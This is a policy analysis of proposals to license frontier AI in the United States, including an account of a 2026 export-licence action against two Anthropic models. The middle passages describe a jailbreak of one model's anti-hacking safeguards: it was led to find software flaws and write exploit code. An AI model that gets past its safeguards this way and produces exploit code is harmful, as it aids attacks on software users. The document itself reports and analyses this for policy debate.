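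Fees would give the agency money for expert staff without its having to seek that money from Congress each year. But thousands of companies pay fees to the FDA, whereas an AI agency might get most of its income from five or six developers. If it revoked one developer's licence, it could lose a fifth of its budget. A legislature could let the agency make up the loss by raising the remaining companies' fees, although those companies would then pay more because of a rival's offence.

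### Collecting information first

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It covers models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme within 90 days to test them for dangerous behaviour. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on 29 September.

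The bill's wording, as quoted by congress.wiki, suggests a requirement weaker than a licence. It forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system unless they comply with the duties it places on developers, which mainly concern giving the department information. A developer that supplied all the required information could apparently release a model that had done badly in the department's tests. In that respect the bill is closer to compulsory registration. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025), however, described it as requiring "testing and approval before deployment", which would make it a licence.

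The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million per day of violation. The hypothetical developer in the earlier discussion of deterrence lost about $33 million per day of suspension, so it would rather pay the minimum fine than take its model off the market. But the fine has no stated maximum, and a court might well set it higher for a company that openly defied the law.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, praised the bill as a foundation in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Under the bill, the department would mostly collect information, which it would use to advise Congress on further rules. A later law could then impose a licence, with better evidence about what standard to set. Reason objected to this advisory role because the advice could extend to nationalisation.

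In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies, selected by something like their annual spending on AI research. Most other proposals regulate models, selected by the number of operations used to train them. Much of what makes a developer safe or dangerous, such as its security, its internal use of unreleased models and its willingness to report bad news, applies to the whole company. Under this approach, a company also can't escape the rules by splitting its work among several smaller models.

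Their argument is about whom to regulate and does not require a licence. If a legislature combined the two, the licence would cover the whole company, so revoking it would also stop everything harmless that the company does. As a compromise, the law could put the duties on the company but let the regulator withdraw permission one model at a time.

### A ban with a licence beneath it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September 2026 and published its text on 23 September. It contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licence.

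The bill sponsored by Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

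The bill's pause covers systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, nobody could develop or sell such systems commercially without a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would also submit plans before developing each system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

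The ban and the licence are hard to reconcile because the bill also outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Any one of six traits is enough, including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that another of the six is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the sponsors said in September that current models can automate research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research.

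If Reason is right, the ban covers the models that the licence was meant for, and the department would have only weaker systems left to approve. A supporter could accept this and reply that today's models are already too dangerous. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might remove the prohibited capability from a banned model and then apply for approval. But it is doubtful that anyone can remove a model's ability to do AI research while leaving it useful for other programming.

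Sanders and Casar promise the "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate or evade the pause or the bans, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A corporate death penalty usually means that the state dissolves the company. That goes further than revoking a licence, because a company that loses its licence still exists and can apply again or turn to other work.

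Dissolving the company does not dispose of its models, though. Creditors would want to sell them, and the most likely buyers would be other AI companies. The summary addresses this problem only for superintelligence itself, whose destruction the department would supervise. The threat of dissolution would also be hard to believe, for the same reasons that prosecutors were reluctant to destroy another auditor after Arthur Andersen.

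The threat of prison might deter developers when the threat of losing a licence doesn't. A developer that expects to gain $100 billion by cutting corners may be willing to risk a licence worth $20 billion, but its executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. According to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, in which someone knowingly runs a serious risk of breaking the law without intending to. A developer that tests its model for forbidden traits and finds a hint of one has created evidence against itself, so the penalties might lead some companies to test less. Making testing a condition of the charter would reduce that temptation.

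Before the November 2026 elections, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar told an interviewer in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" in the new Congress, aimed only at AI that builds better AI, and thought it might win some Republican votes. He may be right, since Sanders attended an AI conference in September alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

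Trump is a bigger obstacle than the party balance in Congress. Roll Call reported that he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the full bill is very unlikely to become law before he leaves office in January 2029. The pared-down version has a better chance, but it appears to contain a ban without a licence.

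### Who would gain from licences

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because existing companies profit when the government keeps newcomers out, as it does by requiring a licence. Smith favours licensing but warns that overly complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies.

The usual reply, that a compute threshold spares small developers, is no longer very convincing at 10^25 operations. Renting 2,900 chips, enough to train a model at that threshold in 100 days, would cost about $17 million at $2.50 an hour each, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If a safety case cost $50 million to prepare, it would nearly quadruple the start-up's bill, to about $67 million, but add only 5% for a company spending $1 billion on a training run. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt the start-up but miss some capable models, and better training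 methods will keep making any fixed threshold less reliable.

Defenders of licensing can also argue that licences would reduce competition less at the frontier than in a trade such as hairdressing, because the cost of data centres already limits the number of competitors. Licences might still keep out the next entrant, and a regulator that deals with only a few companies could come to share their view of the industry. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff, which would help with the most obvious problem, officials who hope for a job at a company they regulate. Such rules also make it harder to hire people who understand frontier models, since most of them work for the developers.

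Altman's record is some evidence against the view that AI companies want licensing to protect themselves from competition. In May 2023 he suggested to a Senate committee an agency that could take licences away. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. OpenAI was by then far larger and better able to bear the costs, so if he had wanted licences mainly to keep out rivals, he had more reason to want them in 2025 than in 2023. He may have been following policymakers in Washington, whose emphasis had moved from safety to competition with China. By September 2026, Fortune was listing him, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, among the tech leaders at odds with Trump's resistance to greater oversight, though this does not necessarily mean he supported licensing again.

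### Tests and people to run them

A licensing agency needs a way to judge whether a model is safe. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was at a very early stage and that even leading developers found new problems after releasing their models. He also noted that most of the experts worked in industry and universities. Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford examined licensing together with disclosure, registration and auditing, and questioned whether governments had the technical methods and institutions to carry out any of them well.

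When tests are poor, licensing decisions depend almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose nobody can show that a model is either safe or dangerous. If the law requires the developer to prove safety, as ControlAI's rule about safety cases does, the agency must refuse every application, which amounts to a ban. If the law requires the agency to prove danger, the agency must approve every application. Two legislators could vote for the same licensing bill while expecting opposite outcomes.

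Vague criteria make this worse. The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal programme would study adverse incidents that include threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", as quoted in Reason. No laboratory test can predict what a model will do to the labour market. An agency could reasonably collect data on such effects, but if it could refuse a licence because of them, it would have a pretext for refusing almost any model.

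Even without perfect tests, a regulator can enforce requirements from the first day. It can check whether a developer stores its model weights securely, admits inspectors, reports incidents and runs the evaluations it promised. Smith would make verified evaluations a condition of the licence and tighten the requirements as methods improve. A well-run company could meet these requirements and still build a dangerous model, so the case for this approach depends on the regulator developing better tests in the meantime.

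### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, and revoking a licence afterwards does not recall copies that others have already downloaded. Critics conclude that revocable licences are useless for open models, and supporters of open models fear that regulators will agree and ban open models.

In the expected-value example from the start of this discussion, with a possible harm of 10,000 units, the licence was worth −19 (81 units of benefit less 100 of harm), and the power to revoke it raised that to 31. The licence is worth 31 if people can use the model only through the developer's own servers, but −19 if the weights are published, because the model can then no longer be recalled and revocation doesn't help. A regulator could therefore sensibly approve a model as a service and refuse permission to publish it.

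This comparison is biased against open models because it assumes that both forms bring the same benefits. Researchers can study published weights in ways that a company might not allow, and users can run them privately and without worrying that the company will raise its prices or close. In the example, the benefits of publication would have to be about 23% greater than those of the service for publication to be worth allowing, and about 62% greater for it to be the better choice. If the possible harm were much smaller, publication would easily be worth allowing.

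Under a staged licence, the developer would first offer the model as a service for some months, while the regulator could still withdraw it, and only then apply to publish the weights. The delay would be a drawback for open developers, and rare dangers might still escape notice. But the regulator would have more evidence when it decided whether to allow publication, which cannot be reversed.

ControlAI's other proposed licences would extend control a little further. A company that adapted a published model would need an application licence to sell the result, and data centres would have to know who was running large jobs on their chips. Neither requirement would stop a criminal from running a published model on a few chips of their own, if the model was small enough.

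### Developers in other countries

An American agency can't use revocation against a Chinese developer that doesn't need its licence. Roll Call reported that some people, including some in the tech industry, had told Casar that a mandatory domestic pause made no sense without an international agreement. If the strictest country falls behind, it loses the benefits of AI and its influence over the rules.

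Sanders and Casar answer by combining domestic limits with diplomacy. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. The two also mention export controls. The pause would begin the day the bill became law, but agreements take years.

A deployment licence can reach some foreign developers that a pause cannot, because it can apply to anyone who wants to sell in the country, wherever they trained the model. American customers are valuable enough that many foreign developers would apply. China already has a similar system. Since August 2023 it has required companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public to register their services and pass security assessments, and in practice officials decide which ones may launch. These rules are mainly about political content, so they are not evidence that China would accept limits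 on dangerous capabilities, but they weaken the argument that prior approval by itself destroys a country's AI industry.

Restricting market access does not stop a foreign laboratory from using its model secretly or publishing the weights. To prevent that, a government would need control over chips or a treaty with inspections. How much this counts against a domestic licence depends on which danger concerns people most. A licence reduces the risk that an American company will lose control of its own model, whatever China does, but it may increase the risk that China will gain a military advantage.

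### Free speech

American courts are hostile to prior restraints, rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. Whether an AI licence is a prior restraint depends on whether developing or releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a federal rule that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before any final ruling. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

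In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set conditions for any licence to speak. The censor must carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and go to court promptly if it wants to forbid the film. The main attraction of an AI licence is a nearly opposite arrangement, in which the applicant has to prove safety and wait. If *Freedman* applied in full, the government could still require licences but would lose most of the reason for doing so.

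Supporters reply that a model is mostly a machine. Courts give the government more room to regulate what a thing does if the burden on expression is only a side effect. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. A licence condition about writing working malware could be defended in a similar way. A condition about persuasive disinformation, which Anderljung and colleagues list among their examples of dangerous capabilities, would be much harder to defend, since the First Amendment protects persuasion.

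The stage at which a licence is required probably matters too. Training a model in a data centre looks more like industrial activity than publishing its weights does, and publishing a paper about it is plainly speech. Development licences may therefore be easier to defend against constitutional challenges than licences to publish, even though regulators have less evidence during development. Courts have barely begun to consider the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage of the case that a chatbot's output was speech.

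In their study of American law, Mark and Scher raise doubts about agencies acting without a clear statute. They also see the First Amendment as a serious risk for limits on AI research and releases, but think careful drafting can manage it. National security might justify a restriction in an extreme case. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar information, so the order could no longer keep it secret. The government dropped the case, which makes it a weak precedent.

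### Lost innovation

Every licence delays some good products. The best-known evidence comes from medicines. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had since fallen by more than half. He concluded that patients had lost more by going without new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. The law probably caused part of the decline, but nobody knows exactly how much.

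The same delay might do more harm in AI than in medicine, because a model goes out of date faster than a drug. Casar stressed that his bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. His reply addresses the concern about delay for specialised systems below the threshold, but less well for general-purpose models, which medical researchers also use.

The length of the delay depends on which stage needs the licence. Suppose an agency takes three months to review each model. If it reviews only releases, the developer can train its next model in the meantime, and each generation comes out three months late. If the developer also has to wait three months for permission before each training run, the delays add up, and the fourth generation comes out more than a year late. The agency could avoid most of this delay by accepting applications while the previous run was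 still going, but it would then have to approve each run before anyone had tested the previous model.

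## The export licence imposed on two Claude models in June 2026

Congress had passed none of these schemes when the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter on 12 June 2026 that it needed an export licence for two AI models it had released three days earlier. An export licence is government permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night, and the department dropped the requirement 18 days later. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI.

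### The executive order of 2 June

The order followed alarm in Washington about Anthropic's Mythos, a model announced in April that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which officials would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

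*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft hours before it was due, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. One worry was that voluntary review would turn into licensing. The order Trump eventually signed therefore stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

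This disclaimer applied only to that one section, and a later section preserved every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### How Anthropic came to switch the models off

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

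On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a "jailbreak", a way Amazon's researchers had found to get round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that the caller did not describe. Anthropic left both models running.

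At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

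A foreign national here meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic already kept its models from foreign adversaries, but it had no quick way to tell a Canadian student in Ohio from an American one. Many of its staff were foreigners who needed the models for their work. By about 10 p.m. the public, including Americans, had lost access to Fable 5 because of the export rule. Anthropic might have been able to restrict Mythos 5 more narrowly, because it knew which organisations were using it.

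The first relief came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote again to say that listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 remained unavailable until he lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it from 1 July.

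The letter of 30 June came with conditions. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The exact terms of these commitments are not public. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or "should circumstances change".

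### Two accounts of the cause

A senior administration official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and said the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously. The official also said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

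Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws in its tests. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

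The two accounts of what happened on the Friday conflict less than they seem to. Officials wanted the model withdrawn, and Anthropic kept it running. The company says it never refused to *fix* anything, which may also be true. The more important disagreement is over how dangerous the jailbreak was.

The public evidence on this point mostly supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, so neither her assessment nor the comparison is fully independent.

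The government has published no evidence for its side. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). Officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is unclear which evaluation Kessler meant.

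Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, so the settlement still inconveniences users.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian technology that has military uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the department's regulations lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

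Is-informed letters are fairly common. The department usually sends them to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world, including citizens of allied countries who live in the United States. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that some public evidence pointed to a risk from foreign spies, given what the models can do, but know of no precedent for answering it with a worldwide requirement.

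It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Someone in Toronto who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the department lacked this power.

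For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on its rules on "deemed exports", which treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model. The department had explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it. The rules even exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

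The department could reply in two ways. First, a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, so access may gradually transfer some of the technology. Second, Rozenshtein suggests that an answer explaining how to attack a computer system might itself be controlled technology. This second argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

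Controlling the weights themselves would have been much easier to defend in law but would have done almost nothing about the jailbreak, since ordinary users never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some who might have been needed to fix the problem. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees this as a general mismatch, because export law regulates transfers across borders while AI companies mostly sell access to their models.

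### Little review by courts or other agencies

Because the ordinary rules on revoking licences don't apply to export controls, Anthropic had no right under them to see the evidence or to correct the fault first. A court can still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but these claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer challenged its place on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, because the company had to show that the Commerce Department broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Under that test, a court might well uphold a debatable reading of the word "export".

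Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, was an Anthropic customer and had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, asking a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. No court seems to have ruled on the case by early December 2026. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge may decide that there is nothing left to settle. Courts sometimes still hear such a case if the government could easily repeat what it did, and it would help Legion that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

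Anthropic negotiated with the government, which was probably sensible for a company that was losing customers every day and faced criminal penalties if it misjudged the law. But if every developer in that position settles within weeks, courts may never decide whether the government has this power.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked what evidence the Commerce Department had, what Anthropic would have to do to get the control lifted, and whether officials had followed the consultation process that the act requires for controls on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler partly answered them in July, testifying that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments. The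 Commerce Department could therefore impose the licence requirement on its own, but would normally have consulted those three departments, which review export licence applications, before granting a licence.

### OpenAI waits for clearance

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

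OpenAI agreed to a staggered rollout. The next day, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it announced a preview for a small group of customers and said that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI would share names and the government would respond. By OpenAI's own assessment, the model had not reached the company's threshold for critical danger in cybersecurity. The administration had cleared a general release by 8 July, after the public had waited about two weeks, and Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI would launch the next day.

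OpenAI described this as voluntary, and no official had cited a law that required it. But the company had just seen a competitor's best model become unavailable in an evening. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, but few are likely to decline after the letter to Anthropic.

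Tillipman, who studies government procurement, describes another source of pressure, which requires neither a statute nor anything called a licence. The main developers all want government contracts, and agencies can favour or require models that have been through the review. In a June memorandum, the president told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with the memorandum's AI policies. Suppliers that build on a developer's model may then demand the same from the developer.

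### An unpublished framework

The administration reviewed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework itself is not classified, but its tests and threshold are, according to The Next Web. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry feared companies outside the meeting would stay out of the scheme because they knew so little about it.

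The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

Some of the secrecy makes sense. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry officials most. Tillipman accepts this but thinks it cannot justify hiding the standard itself or denying companies a way to challenge a decision. She proposes that CAISI publish the method and put the details of threats in a classified annex.

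The framework also leaves out open models. From a safety point of view this is backwards, because Anthropic withdrew Fable in a few hours, which would have been impossible if the model's weights had been published. The administration may have wanted to spare American open models a delay that their Chinese rivals don't face, but it has not publicly explained the choice.

### Whether this was licensing

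California's suspension of Cruise's robotaxi permits is a useful comparison, because it too was sudden and had no end date.

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company need permission before launch? | Yes, at each stage | No |
| Reasons | Four legal grounds, announced publicly | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, in a private letter |
| Hearing | On request, after the suspension | None offered |
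| Steps to regain permission | Explain the crash, test a remedy, explain the missing footage | Apply for a licence, with no criteria stated |

The events of June had several parts of a licence regime. The government forbade something, allowed it for listed organisations, attached conditions, and threatened to withdraw permission again. At first there was no general prohibition, because the letter applied only to two products of one company. Officials soon partly filled that gap when one told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. This is a rough rule, and developers cannot measure their own models against it.

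Without a published standard, companies have to guess what officials will object to. They may add safeguards that protect nobody, drop useful features, or put their effort into staying on good terms with the White House. Deterrence works best when a company knows which conduct will lead officials to revoke its licence. If it doesn't know, a strong sanction can discourage harmless conduct about as much as dangerous conduct.

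Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump and now a critic, says the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, similarly argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did.

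The administration points to the executive order, which calls the framework voluntary. When a Republican congressman asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". This flexibility has some merit, because models change in months and a detailed rule written in June could have been obsolete by December. But the department could have stated its reasons and a route to compliance in the letter, which would have taken a page or two and required no rulemaking.

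### The case for acting early

Supporters of the intervention can reasonably defend what the Commerce Department did on 12 June. Officials had a warning from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and had little to gain from exaggerating. Very many people had access to the model, and a shutdown, unlike a serious cyberattack, can be undone. The department acted within about a day, whereas California's DMV let Cruise's cars keep driving for 11 days after it had seen the full video of the crash.

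If the shutdown cost Anthropic and its customers $1 billion, to take an illustrative figure, it would have been worthwhile if it had a 1% chance of preventing an attack that did more than $100 billion of damage. But if attackers could do the same things with eight other models, the shutdown had almost no chance of preventing an attack, however dangerous the jailbreak looked. Whether it was worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how Fable compared with other models. The department could have paused Fable for a few days while CAISI made that comparison. Someone who thinks it was right to act on 12 June may still think that 30 June was much too late to stop, because 18 days is a tenth of a frontier model's useful life if it stays ahead of its rivals for about six months.

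Despite his criticism, Conner allows that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the decision implied. It argued that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so recalling a model over such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases. Reddie similarly thinks that a rule requiring models to be impossible to jailbreak might leave no useful frontier models.

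A workable rule would therefore need a threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. Anthropic is proposing a standard that would probably have kept its own model online, which is a good reason for someone else to have the final say.

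### Political misuse

The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. In February and March 2026, after a dispute over military use of the company's models, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the record justifying these actions as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In a related case, a divided appeals court panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic asked that court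 to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

None of these rulings was about the export letter, and the evidence that the letter had a political motive is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the government lifted the controls within three weeks, and it also held back a model from OpenAI, with which it had much better relations. People outside the government cannot determine much more without the standard, because they cannot check whether officials applied it evenly.

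Conner worries more about future decisions. He gives two hypothetical examples of what could happen under secret rules. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. A president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* adds that large developers may not resist such a system, although smaller companies would be harmed most. A company confident of its access to the White House can gain more from official discretion than from equal rules.

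China already uses prior approval of AI for political control. Article 4 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, bans content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, and requires services to uphold "core socialist values". Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. TC260-003, an official technical document from February 2024, explains how to do the assessment. The company must draw up at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer.

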